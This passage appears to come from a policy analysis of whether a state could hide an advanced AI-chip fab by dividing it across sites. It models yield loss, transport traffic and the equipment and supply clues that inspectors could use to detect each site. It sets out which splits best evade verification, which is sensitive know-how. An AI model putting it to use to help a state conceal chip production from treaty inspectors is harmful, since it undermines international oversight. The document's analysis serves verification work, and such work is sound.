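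The owner can also shorten the wait by buying more machines. With two machines at each site instead of one, each machine would be busy only 45 percent of the time and the average wait would drop to about a quarter of a processing time. But the plant would then need four machines to do the work of two. The same waste appears on a smaller scale in the model of Hassoun and colleagues, where the ten least-used machine groups all have a second machine only as a spare. For a state that struggles to import chipmaking machines, needing extra ones is probably a worse problem than the delay.

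A step-type split largely avoids this loss because it keeps all the scanners at one site and all the implanters at another. Only the machines that several sites need, such as those for cleaning and measurement, have to be divided.

### Whether a state could accept slow production

A government that wanted a secret supply of AI chips might not care whether each chip took 90 days or 125 to make, because delay does not by itself reduce steady output. Once the example plant has filled up with wafers, it can finish 5,000 a month at either cycle time, provided that it has enough machines and loses no wafers along the way. With the longer cycle time, it just has more unfinished wafers in the plant at any given time.

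The delay postpones the first chips by 35 days, and the divided plant never makes up the lost output. A year after the first wafer enters production, a single-site plant has finished about 45,800 wafers and the divided one 40,000. The gap of about 5,800 wafers equals the increase in unfinished stock and represents up to 379,000 chips, including defective ones. It is 13 percent of the single-site plant's output in the first year but 2 percent of its total after five years.

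Losing five weeks matters little if the state expects to run the plant for many years, especially compared with the two years that SK hynix needed to convert its Wuxi fab. The first year matters much more if the state wants as many chips as possible before other countries notice and respond. With 280 transfers of twelve hours each, the first chips would take 230 days instead of 90, and the plant would lose about half of its first-year output.

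Slow production is a bigger problem when something goes wrong, because faults can take longer to correct. If engineers change an early step and must wait for finished wafers to see whether the change worked, a plant with a 90-day cycle time can complete four consecutive trials in a year. At 125 days, it can complete only two, with a third almost done. Until a correction works, the plant may keep making bad wafers at its full rate. A new plant has many faults to correct before its yield is acceptable.

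## Slower improvement of yield

A new chip process usually starts with a low yield, and engineers raise it by removing one cause of failure after another. They measure wafers during production, test the finished chips, trace each fault to a machine or step, make a change, and run more wafers to see whether it worked. The industry calls each round a cycle of learning. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Process Watch*, extra measurement early in development can reduce both the number of cycles needed to fix a problem and the length of each cycle. Dividing a fab tends to increase both, because results arrive later and the people who need them may work at different sites.

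### Tracing one fault

*Optimized Management of Excursions in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Nduhura-Munga, Dauzère-Pérès and colleagues, 2011) gives a simplified example of how engineers trace a fault. One lot of 25 wafers goes through polishing, lithography and etching, and an inspection then finds too many defects, which any of the three machines could have caused. The lot was at the polisher at 11:00 and at the inspection machine at 15:00. The polisher takes an hour per lot, so by then four lots may have the same damage. If the engineers need another ten hours to find the source, the number rises to 14 lots, or 350 wafers.

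The engineers first try to rule machines out. If a later lot went through the etcher and passed inspection, the etcher is probably fine, which leaves the polisher and the scanner. They then measure another lot, chosen to help them decide between the two. Nduhura-Munga and colleagues built a prototype for an STMicroelectronics plant in Crolles, France, that counts the wafers each machine has processed since its last inspection, so engineers can immediately list the suspect machines and lots. The researchers report that it could greatly shorten the analysis, but they don't give a figure.

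For a less obvious fault, engineers compare many lots by the machines they passed through. Suppose that 48 lots each went through one of two polishers and one of two etchers:

| Polisher | Etcher | Lots | Lots with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 12 | 6 |
| A | Y | 12 | 5 |
| B | X | 12 | 1 |
| B | Y | 12 | 0 |

The fault appears in 11 of the 24 lots from polisher A but only 1 of the 24 from polisher B. The etchers differ much less, with 7 faulty lots from X and 5 from Y. The engineers would stop polisher A, look for a cause such as a worn pad, and run a few lots after the repair to check that the fault is gone.

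This comparison works only if the lots take different routes. If every lot from polisher A went to etcher X and every lot from polisher B went to etcher Y, the engineers could not tell which machine was at fault. Transport between sites makes this more likely, because lots that travel together may stay together at the next machines. Transport also adds possible causes of low yield, such as a dirty container, a rough journey or a long wait.

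Using separate sites also lets a fault damage more wafers before anyone notices it. If the polisher, scanner and etcher were at three sites and each transfer took six hours, as assumed above, the lot would reach inspection 16 hours after polishing instead of four. By then, 16 lots could have the damage. After ten more hours of analysis, the total would be 26 lots, or 650 wafers. A measuring machine at the polishing site would catch some faults much sooner, but others appear only after the next layer is patterned.

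### Correcting one step with data from another

Fabs also use measurements to make small corrections before a wafer goes out of specification. If a film is slightly too thick, the polisher can spend longer on that lot. Engineers call this feed-forward, because data from one step changes a later one. If the etched lines are too wide, the scanner can adjust the exposure for the next lots, which is called feedback.

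Feed-forward can work between sites, since the data will arrive long before the wafers. But the wafers may change on the way. Two steps can give different results if they are hours apart instead of minutes, so differences in journey time add variation that the first site's measurements don't capture.

Feedback suffers more. If a machine drifts steadily, the error when a correction arrives is roughly:

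error = drift per lot × lots processed before the result arrives

Suppose that a scanner takes 20 minutes per lot and that the width of the lines it prints drifts by an assumed 0.05 nm with each lot. If engineers measure the etched lines two hours after exposure, the scanner has processed six more lots and the error has grown to 0.3 nm. A six-hour transfer to a separate etching site extends the delay to eight hours, so the scanner processes 24 lots and the error reaches 1.2 nm, or 6 percent of the width of a 20 nm line. Faster communication between the sites would not help, because engineers cannot measure the etched lines until the wafers have arrived and been etched.

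Waiting for measurements leaves equipment idle even within a single fab. In *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces*, Fong (1998) used records of hundreds of batches from three facilities to study whether Intel's furnaces should start a new batch before engineers had measured the previous one. Starting early keeps the furnace busy, but if the furnace has drifted out of specification, the fab will probably lose two batches instead of one. Intel had allowed early starts in one generation of its process and then required furnaces to wait in the next. If the measurements were made at another site, waiting would leave the furnace idle for hours longer, and not waiting could put several batches at risk.

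### Secrecy between sites

A government hiding a fab might also keep staff at one site from knowing what the others do. In the example with 48 lots, engineers who could see only the etching records would find 7 faulty lots from one etcher and 5 from the other. They might spend days examining etcher X, which works properly. The polishing site would have the faulty machine but might never learn which of its lots had failed.

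A central team with access to all the records could make the full comparison. It would then have to deal with every serious fault at every site, often without having seen the machines. Sending the records to the team would also create data traffic that other countries might intercept.

Idé and Miyaguchi (2025), in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis*, write that tracing defects across a whole fab still depends heavily on manual analysis by experts. An expert on polishing and an expert on etching can often solve a problem faster if they can look at the same wafer and talk freely. The delay that secrecy would cause is hard to estimate because a government could relax the rules for its senior engineers.

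### Whether faster production improves yield

There are two common explanations for why slow production might lower yield. One is that wafers spend longer in the fab, so they have more time to collect particles or react with the air. The other is that slow production delays learning.

The evidence for the physical explanation is weak. *Empirical results on the relationship between die yield and cycle time* (Cunningham and Shanthikumar, 1996) compared individual lots from four high-volume fabs and found that the correlation between a lot's cycle time and its yield was often statistically insignificant. The paper also showed that averaging the data over time, as some other analyses had done, makes the correlation look stronger than it is.

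This result does not rule out slower learning. Two lots that a fab makes in the same month benefit from the same past improvements, even if one spends an extra week in a queue. Comparing them is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if every lot took five weeks longer. Mike Hillis, a contributor to a newsletter on INFICON's website, makes a similar distinction. He believes cycle time affects yield mainly through cycles of learning, because modern fabs are clean and many defects come from particular events at machines.

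As described earlier, a longer cycle time exposes more wafers to faults that only the final test reveals. Leachman and Ding (2011) calculate the resulting loss in *Excursion Yield Loss and Cycle Time Reduction in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They measure it in revenue and assume that chip prices fall steadily, but revenue and prices would matter little to a government that wants the chips for itself.

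Robinson observes in *Fab Trade-Offs* that fabs regularly accept longer cycle times in return for higher yields. Time spent on useful inspection is therefore very different from time spent driving wafers between sites.

### A year of learning in the example plant

The running example can show how much a longer cycle might matter. Suppose that the plant starts with 0.5 killing defects per square centimetre and that each cycle of learning removes 30 percent of those that remain. After t days, the defect density is:

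D = 0.5 × 0.7^(t/T)

T is the length of a learning cycle in days. If engineers have to wait for finished wafers, T is 90 days at a single site and 125 days if all the lithography is at a separate site, because the transfers add 35 days. The formula spreads the improvement evenly over each cycle. Putting D into the earlier yield formula, e^(−AD), gives these results for the chip of 8 square centimetres:

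| Time since learning began | Yield with a 90-day cycle | Yield with a 125-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% |
| Six months | 14% | 9% |
| One year | 39% | 24% |
| Two years | 80% | 61% |
| Three years | 95% | 84% |

After a year, 5,000 wafers would give about 127,000 good chips at the single site and 79,000 at the divided plant. The divided plant would take another 142 days to reach a yield of 39 percent, because it loses 35 days in each of the roughly four cycles it needs. These figures leave out damage during transport. Including the loss assumed earlier for 140 transfers would lower the divided plant's yield after a year from 24 percent to about 14 percent.

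A stage split does much better. With one six-hour transfer, the yield after a year is still about 39 percent. If separating pairs of machines added another six days of queueing, the yield would be about 35 percent.

The calculation probably overestimates the length of a cycle. Engineers start new lots before earlier ones finish, so they can work on many problems at once. The full delay applies only when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. Engineers also use short test runs, in which a wafer goes through only the steps they want to study. A test of three mask layers might take about four days instead of 90.

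Short tests do not remove the disadvantage of a separate lithography site, though. Three layers need six transfers, which add a day and a half to the four days, the same 39 percent increase as for a complete wafer. Giving test lots priority would help both plants, but the single site more. With the urgent cycle times estimated earlier, the formula gives a yield after a year of 92 percent at a single site (34 days) and 55 percent with separate lithography (69 days). Real engineers would probably struggle to find and fix faults that quickly.

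The assumption that each cycle removes 30 percent of defects may also be too generous. If each cycle removed 15 percent, yields after a year would be 13 percent with the 90-day cycle and 8 percent with the 125-day cycle. Learning depends on more than the number of cycles. *Yield learning curve models in semiconductor manufacturing* presents models that combine total output, elapsed time and the rate of production. The example plant is small, so it is at a disadvantage by those measures even before it is split. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, nine times as many as the example plant.

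### What AI tools can speed up

AI could reduce the time engineers spend on each fault. *SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that examine an image of a defect, look up similar cases and machine data, suggest causes and recommend new machine settings. The system writes a report in 48 seconds, whereas experts can take several hours to review the images and write one. The full investigation, including physical analysis of the chip, can take days or weeks.

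The test is better evidence of the system's speed than of its ability to find the right cause. The system classified 92 percent of 140 test images correctly, but about a third of the images in the data set were synthetic. One language model wrote the data set's reports, and another graded the system's reasoning. But the system runs on LLaVA-1.6, a small model far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so much better tools are probably possible.

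Idé and Miyaguchi tested a different method on real production data from 787 wafers made at a research fab in Albany, New York. They trained a model on the wafers' histories, each hundreds of steps long, to estimate how much each step contributed to a wafer's defects. The model's predictions of defect density correlated with the measured values at 0.87, compared with 0.61 for a simpler model. Predicted defects rose most where wafers had waited unusually long at particular machines.

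Such a model could help a divided fab by making predictions from a partial history, so engineers might not always have to wait for the final test. It could also identify the journeys or waits that do the most damage. However, it needs a complete history of each wafer, so someone has to combine the records from every site. Kaushik's system also benefited more from machine data than from records of similar past defects. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an assistant that searches several sources to answer an engineer's question. Rules that withheld one site's data from another would make all of these tools less useful.

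AI also can't make a wafer travel faster. Suppose that diagnosis adds two weeks to every cycle, so a cycle takes 104 days at the single site and 139 at the divided plant. If AI eliminated those two weeks at the divided plant only, its cycle would fall to 125 days, still longer than the single site's, and its yield after a year would be 24 percent, compared with 32 percent at the single site. In practice, the single site could use the same tools.

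### Copying a process that already works

A government could avoid much of this learning by copying a process from a fab where it already works well. Intel's experience shows that this is possible but difficult. For its 1 micron generation, Intel let each factory change the equipment and process as it adopted them, and the second and third factories then took several months to catch up with the first. At 0.8 microns, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and yields took about a year to match. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998) also concludes from Intel's 1 micron experience that uncontrolled changes by engineers can limit output.

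Intel responded with a policy called Copy Exactly, which it developed for the 0.5 micron generation. A new factory copies everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Engineers check that the gases, temperatures and pressures match, then compare in turn the results of each step, the test structures and the finished chips. Once the factories match, an approved change has to go into all of them, usually within a week.

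Two new 0.5 micron factories reached the same yields as the development line. When a fault appeared in the metal lines, engineers found the cause, a typing error in a machine's recipe, within a week because they had so few differences to check. Intel's accounts are good evidence that a factory can start with a mature process instead of learning it again. They don't show exactly how much the copying contributed, because Intel is describing its own policy and other things changed between generations.

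Small differences between buildings can also affect yield. In Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 65 nm yields already at 90 nm level*, a manager at Intel's plant in Chandler, Arizona, explains that a difference in humidity alone can change yield substantially. His staff spent weeks matching the air to that of the Oregon factory where Intel had developed the process. Machines also need repeated matching. *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bharadwaja H., Jandial and colleagues, 2025) explains that giving machines the same fixed settings is not enough, because parts age, recipes change and fabs switch between products.

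More recently, Intel has been increasing production on its advanced 18A process at two sites. According to a research firm's note reported in Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, Intel has fixed a problem that made some wafers much worse than others. But each site does the whole sequence of steps, as TSMC's large fabs do.

A divided fab cannot copy a normal one exactly, because moving wafers between sites changes the process. Splitting production by stage adds one such change, at a point the owner can choose. A separate lithography site would add 140 journeys, and the engineers would have to learn their effects from the beginning.

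Even so, a good copy would greatly reduce the output lost to slow learning. If the example plant copied a process with a defect density of 0.12 instead of starting at 0.5, its yield would start at 38 percent, ignoring damage during transport. A year later, the yield would be 80 percent with the 90-day cycle and 71 percent with the 125-day cycle, so the divided plant would make about 11 percent fewer good chips instead of 38 percent fewer.

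Copying is a realistic option for China in particular. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* that SMIC is licensing its two most advanced processes, N+2 and N+3, to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction. The engineers who developed a process could then help another company adopt it. A state without its own advanced chipmaker would have no comparable process to copy.

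### Yields of advanced Chinese chips

The process being copied may need further improvement. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's N+3 process and compared it with a chip made with TSMC's N6 process. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into each square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's 108 million. But without EUV machines, SMIC needs more steps to make its finest patterns, and Ahmad and Wagner judge its process less mature and more expensive.

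Public yield figures for Huawei's AI chips are rough. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, cite an early 2025 Financial Times report that the Ascend 910C's yield had risen to nearly 40 percent, with a target of 60 percent. Bank analysts were more pessimistic. Morgan Stanley estimated 30 percent for the related 910B in 2025, rising to 70 percent by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Saleem, in *Mizuho*, reports a similar estimate of about 30 percent from another bank.

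These figures suggest that the running example assumes fairly fast learning. The 910C contains two processor dies of about 6.65 square centimetres each. If the bank's estimates for the 910B refer to single dies of that size, its forecast implies that defect density would fall by about 70 percent in two years. In the example with the 90-day cycle, it falls by 94 percent in the same time. But SMIC was no longer starting a new process in 2025, and the easiest improvements usually come first.

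Designers can raise the yield by making dies smaller as well as by adding spare circuits. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Huawei's newer Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 4 square centimetres each, probably because large dies yield poorly on SMIC's process. If 40 percent of the larger dies worked, the simple yield formula predicts that about 58 percent of the smaller ones would work at the same defect density.

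Smaller dies would also reduce the yield that a divided fab loses to slower learning. In the example that starts at 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a die of 4 square centimetres would reach a yield of 62 percent after a year with the 90-day cycle and 49 percent with the 125-day cycle. For a die of 1 square centimetre, the yields would be 89 and 84 percent.

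## What each partial site still reveals

Slower production and lower yields might be worth accepting if dividing a plant made it much harder to recognise. A stage split does little to disguise the plant, because both wafer sites still need most of the same kinds of machine. A step-type split changes each site's appearance more, but it puts an unusual number of one kind of machine, and its supplies, in one place.

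### How large the sites would be

The plant in the running example is small even before it is split across sites. If we assume that each of TSMC's 119-megawatt fabs in Arizona starts 25,000 wafers a month, the example's 5,000 wafers a month would take about 24 megawatts and about 3.6 million litres of city water a day. The plant would have about 250 machines if it had the same ratio of machines to wafers as SEMI's very large fab. At an assumed 30 square metres per machine, including aisles, they would need 7,500 square metres of cleanroom.

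The table divides these totals among the possible sites. The figures are rough estimates and are probably too low, because small plants tend to be less efficient.

| Site | Power | Cleanroom | Main supplies and waste | Missing features of a complete fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography, with EUV | 6 MW | 1,000 m² | Photoresist, solvents, developer | Furnaces, implanters, most acid and fluoride waste |
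| Etching, deposition and all other wafer work | 18 MW | 6,500 m² | Most of the ultrapure water, process gases and acids | Scanners and photoresist |
| Metal wiring above M3 | 7 MW | 2,100 m² | Copper solutions, polishing slurry, fluorinated gases | Implanters, very hot furnaces, the finest lithography |
| Packaging | Outside the 24 MW | Less strict | Plating solutions, solder, finished memory chips | All of the transistor steps |

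Research on secret data centres gives some idea of how visible sites of this size are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which draws 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled chillers that are unusual on a building of its size. Smaller data centres are much harder to pick out, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. A chip production site cannot be that small, but most of the sites in the table use less than 10 megawatts, so inspectors would have to rely more on machines and supplies than on power and cooling.

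### Lithography sites

An EUV scanner is the hardest machine in a fab to acquire quietly. ASML's most advanced models are about the size of a school bus, weigh 180 tons and cost around $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). McGuire told Congress that each scanner has more than 100,000 parts and takes three Boeing 747s to ship.

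The newest type, High-NA, prints finer lines and is larger still. The first one went to Intel in Oregon in 250 crates and 13 truck-sized containers, according to AnandTech's *ASML's First High-NA EUV Litho Scanner Arrives At Intel*. (heise online's *High-NA chips* gives 43 containers, perhaps counting smaller ones.) The assembled machine is three storeys tall, so Intel had to build a taller extension to its fab. An undeclared fab could do without High-NA, since TSMC makes 5 nm and 3 nm chips with ordinary EUV machines.

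EUV scanners also use more electricity than any other machine in a fab, up to 1,400 kilowatts each, according to TechInsights figures published by eeNews Europe. Nearly all of this turns into heat that the site has to remove. Based on SemiAnalysis's estimate for TSMC's 3 nm process, one scanner can make roughly 50,000 exposures a month. If ten of the example's 70 mask layers used EUV, one machine could just keep up, and a careful owner would want a second. Two would draw up to 2.8 megawatts, more than a tenth of the plant's power. Many ordinary factories use that much, so electricity use alone would not identify the site.

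The small number of lawful owners is a better clue. TechInsights tracks only 31 fabs that use EUV and expects another 28 by the end of 2030. Inspectors could realistically account for every machine at so few sites, and an EUV scanner anywhere else would need an explanation.

The machines also need constant care. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce the scanner's light, and a large mirror collects it. A visitor's 2019 account, published by EUV Litho, describes design changes that let technicians reach this mirror without dismantling much of the scanner and add tin without opening the vacuum chamber. The droplet generator had been a major cause of downtime.

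Much of this work falls to the supplier. Service and upgrades for all its machines made up €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*. McGuire believes that China probably could not keep even its older DUV (deep-ultraviolet) scanners running without ASML's help. He was arguing for a ban on such servicing, so he had reason to stress China's dependence, but suppliers do keep engineers at advanced Chinese fabs. The owner of a secret site would have to let these engineers in or manage without them.

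Scanners are also very sensitive to vibration, because a DUV machine has to keep the wafer and photomask aligned to within a few nanometres while moving both at high speed. Builders therefore give scanners very stiff foundations, which are easiest to notice during construction.

### Doing without EUV

A lithography site that used only DUV scanners would be less distinctive, because these machines are smaller, draw far less power and are common in lawful fabs. ASML (2026) reports selling 300 new and 27 used lithography systems of all types in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, about a third of ASML's units went to China, which is roughly 100 machines.

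Printing fine features with DUV instead of EUV takes more exposures. The best DUV scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV. ASML puts the smallest feature that DUV can print at more than 30 nm, against 13 nm for its first EUV machines. SMIC gets around this limit by multiplying the lines after it prints them. From cross-sections of the Huawei chip, Ahmad and Wagner worked out that SMIC probably makes the thin silicon fins of its N+3 transistors by printing lines 128 nm apart and doubling their number twice, which leaves fins 32 nm apart.

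Without EUV, the chips in the example would need 110 mask layers instead of 70, which means 550,000 exposures a month. Assuming a DUV scanner can make 100,000 exposures a month, the site would need six of them, compared with three plus the EUV machines if it used EUV. Doing lithography at a separate site would also take about 220 transfers per lot instead of 140. Avoiding EUV therefore removes the most recognisable machine but adds DUV scanners, transfers and a good deal of etching and deposition.

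A site without EUV still depends on specialised supplies. Chinese companies hold less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresist that the best DUV scanners use, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. At an assumed 2 millilitres per coating, the example would use at most 1,100 litres a month, about five or six drums, so sales records would be much more useful than watching for deliveries.

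### Chinese-made scanners

Inspectors will learn less from ASML's sales records if China can make its own scanners. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company with no website, has begun producing immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind. It plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The first five have reached customers and are being tested for 28 nm production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at about 130 a year.

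Twenty-five scanners would be more than enough for the example plant, so the obstacle is their quality. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase point out that mass production also requires accurate alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. Making 5 nm-class chips without EUV is especially demanding because the patterns from repeated exposures have to line up. In an article on Aishengna, James gives 2038 as the date for the first viable Chinese scanner that can do 7 nm work.

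The new machines still contain foreign parts. SMIC and Huawei are testing a scanner from Yuliangsheng, a company whose engineers have since joined Aishengna. The scanner has projection lenses from the German firm Zeiss, according to a Financial Times report described in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Inspectors would therefore have to track components and second-hand machines as well as new scanners.

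Chinese EUV is further off. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt light source that is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV scanner within ten years. People close to a separate government project in Shenzhen told Reuters that working chips by 2030 were realistic. Even on that timeline, a secret fab built in the next few years could not count on a Chinese EUV scanner.

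The Shenzhen project shows that a lithography site can escape public notice for a while. Former ASML engineers working under false names finished a prototype there in early 2025. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor because they had enlarged it to get more power, yet Reuters first reported it only that December, relying on people who knew about the project. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known sooner. A laboratory with one experimental machine also receives far fewer supplies than a production site.

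### Etching and deposition sites

If only lithography moves elsewhere, the remaining site keeps over 200 of the example's 250 machines and about three-quarters of the power demand. Cleaning also has to stay there because of the queue-time limits, so the site still needs most of the ultrapure water and produces most of the acid waste.

The site's gases are also conspicuous. Etchers use fluorinated gases, and many deposition machines use gases that are toxic or catch fire in air, so the site needs special stores, vacuum pumps, burners and scrubbers. It also needs a lot of nitrogen. Even a tenth of what a large modern fab can use would be about 140 tonnes a day, which would require around seven road tankers of liquid nitrogen daily or a gas plant at the site.

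This site is harder to identify from purchases because it has no scanners. Chinese companies are much better at making etching and deposition machines than scanners, and James reports that their sales now exceed those of KLA, a leading American equipment maker. A large group of Chinese etching machines might never appear in foreign sales records.

Measuring machines are more revealing. McGuire writes that five American, Dutch and Japanese companies supply all of the most advanced measurement and inspection equipment. Every wafer site needs some of it, however the owner divides the process. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends monitoring fab suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases. A customer that bought many etchers and measuring machines but no scanners would stand out in the sales records, as would one that bought scanners but no etchers.

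### Metal wiring sites

A wiring site is a small fab. In the example, a cut after M3 gives it 20 of the 70 mask layers and about 7 megawatts of power demand. It prints, etches, deposits, cleans and measures, and also plates and polishes copper. Its wastewater contains copper and slurry, and etching the insulator between the wires still requires fluorinated gases.

The wiring site needs no ion implanters, so it doesn't need the arsenic and phosphorus compounds they use. It also has no furnaces for activating implanted atoms, because the heat would ruin finished copper wiring. The transistor site has these machines and the finest lithography. It would use about 17 megawatts and look much like the undivided plant.

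A stage split therefore leaves at least one site that looks like a fab, contrary to the claim that none would. The owner might still gain a wiring site that looks like an older fab. If that site makes only coarse upper layers, it can use old scanners, and an agreement that limits advanced chips may allow many such plants. Inspectors could mistake it for one of them, but they should not make that mistake at the transistor site.

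### Packaging sites

Packaging plants reveal the least about wafer production. They are usually separate already, so moving packaging elsewhere does not disguise the other sites. But packaging for AI chips is becoming more like wafer processing. It requires copper plating, accurate bonding and some lithography. According to the trade publication I-Connect007, ASML recently shipped its first scanner for advanced packaging, the XT:260, an i-line machine that uses longer wavelengths than the DUV scanners for advanced chips. Inspectors therefore cannot conclude from a scanner alone that a site makes wafers.

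A steady supply of high-bandwidth memory is a better sign of AI chip production. Only a few companies make this memory, and most AI processors need several stacks of it.

### More support equipment in total

Dividing the plant makes the support systems at each site smaller but increases their total capacity. Suppose a single plant makes ultrapure water with four units, each able to meet a third of the plant's demand, so one can fail without stopping production. Three equal sites would each need two units of that size for the same protection, or six in all. Their combined capacity would be twice the total demand, compared with 1.33 times at the single site.

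Small units also cost more for what they produce. Chemical engineers often assume that the cost of equipment rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. Dividing one plant into k equal ones then multiplies the cost by:

k × (1/k)^0.6 = k^0.4

Three sites would pay about 1.55 times as much for their water systems as one, before adding any spare units.

The same pattern applies to chillers, exhaust treatment, chemical stores and backup generators. Each site also needs its own changing rooms, a filtered area for opening wafer containers, and spare machines for cleaning and measurement. These extra orders cost little compared with the process machines, since McGuire estimates that equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of an advanced fab's capital cost. But they mean that more suppliers and building contractors know that a site has a cleanroom.

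### Lawful sites that cause false alarms

Searching for chip plants by their power use and cooling would cause many false alarms from data centres. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and there are certainly more now. They suggest that thermal images could reveal data centres, which stay at a nearly constant temperature all day, but a chip plant also runs day and night and would look similar. They also warn that satellites may not distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings.

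Other industries share more specific features with chipmaking. Display and solar-cell factories use some of the same deposition gases, drug factories need clean air and purified water, and circuit-board makers discharge copper. The closest matches are lawful plants that make sensors, power chips and disk-drive parts, which use many of the same machines.

The number of false alarms depends on how many such sites there are. If a country had 1,000 of them and a remote check wrongly flagged 5 percent, inspectors would have 50 innocent sites to examine. They would need to be able to visit the flagged sites to find an undeclared fab among them.

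Scher and Thiergart propose that production facilities in important parts of the chip supply chain register with a central verifier. Inspectors could then concentrate on unregistered sites with scanners, etchers or advanced measuring machines. Scher and Thiergart are less sure about tracking raw materials, because many may not be specific enough to AI chips.

Inspectors could settle many of the remaining cases with a short visit. A display factory handles large sheets of glass, and a solar-cell factory handles roughly square wafers in very large numbers. Inspectors would need longer at a sensor plant, because they would have to compare its machines and production records with the chips its operator says it makes.

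## Traces left by transport and coordination

The owner of a divided fab has to move wafers between sites, and regular traffic can lead inspectors from one site to the next, even if each passes for an ordinary factory. The sites also share staff, data, suppliers and money, and these links remain even when few wafers travel.

### How much traffic a split creates

In the running example, separating the transistor stage from the wiring stage means moving about seven lots a day, while giving lithography its own site means about 930 lot movements a day. The table converts these figures into vehicle trips, assuming 20 lots per vehicle.

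| Division | N | Lots moved per day | Loaded trips per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEOL and BEOL apart | 1 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Three successive stages | 2 | 13 | 0.7 |
| All lithography at its own site | 140 | 930 | 47 |
| The same without EUV (110 mask layers) | 220 | 1,470 | 73 |
| Four transfers for every mask layer | 280 | 1,870 | 93 |

Twenty lots hold 500 wafers, which weigh about 64 kilograms without their containers, so a van could carry them. If lithography is done at a separate site, half of the 47 trips a day take wafers to the scanners and half bring them back, so a loaded van would leave each site about once an hour, day and night. The simplest split by stage needs only one loaded van every three days.

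Larger vehicles leaving every four hours would make only 12 loaded trips a day, but one accident could destroy 1,950 wafers, about two-fifths of a month's production.

Neither figure is high for a factory. If the example plant employed as many people per wafer as TSMC's Arizona fabs, it would have about 220 staff, assuming again that each of those fabs starts 25,000 wafers a month. If they all drove to work five days a week, they would make about 310 trips a day, more than six times as many as the wafer vans make.

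The pattern of the wafer trips is more distinctive than their number. The same vehicles, which need steady temperatures and soft suspension, go back and forth between the same sites. They run at night and on holidays because the fab never stops, and they are full in both directions, whereas a delivery van usually returns empty.

Some lawful businesses produce a similar pattern. Car-parts suppliers may deliver to an assembly plant every hour, and food companies run refrigerated vehicles all night. A regular shuttle therefore justifies a closer look at the sites at both ends, but it doesn't prove that they are a split fab. A split fab may also have no shuttle, since wafers can cross between buildings on a covered bridge like the one between SMIC's two fabs.

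### How analysts connect two sites

**Repeated imagery.** A satellite photograph shows a single moment. If each van spent an hour at the lithography site to unload and reload, 23 or so arrivals a day would put a van at the loading bay in nearly every photograph. In the stage split, a van would be there for one hour in 72. If a satellite passed once a day and cloud hid the site on half of the days, analysts would get about 15 usable pictures a month, with about a 19 percent chance that at least one showed the van.

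Radar satellites work through cloud and at night, but small vehicles are harder to identify in radar images than in optical ones. Neither kind of image shows where a parked van goes next. To follow it, analysts would need pictures every few minutes or continuous video. Ordinary imagery is better at showing things that change slowly, such as a new loading bay or a row of identical vans.

**Vehicle and phone locations.** A phone that appears at the same two factories several times a day is a much stronger clue. If each driver makes four loaded trips per shift and works five shifts a week, the 47 daily trips need about 17 drivers, or perhaps 20 to allow for holidays and illness. If analysts have location data for 5 percent of phones, there is a 64 percent chance that the data cover at least one of the 20 drivers' phones, but only a 5 percent chance if a stage split uses a single driver.

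These odds assume that the drivers carry phones and that the data are available. Staff at secure sites often have to leave their phones outside. The government that owns the secret fab may also control the phone networks, in which case inspectors could see the records only if it agreed to share them.

Cameras, microphones and scales in the road surface can record every passing vehicle, but installing them normally requires the host country's consent. Heavy traffic also causes false alarms. Suppose a road carries 10,000 vehicles a day and a system recognises 95 percent of wafer vans but wrongly flags 1 percent of other vehicles. With separate lithography, the system would raise about 45 correct alarms and 100 false ones each day. With a stage split, it would raise more than 300 false alarms for every correct one.

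Number-plate cameras at both sites would remove most of the false alarms in the busier case, because a handful of vans would pass both cameras many times a day and few other vehicles would.

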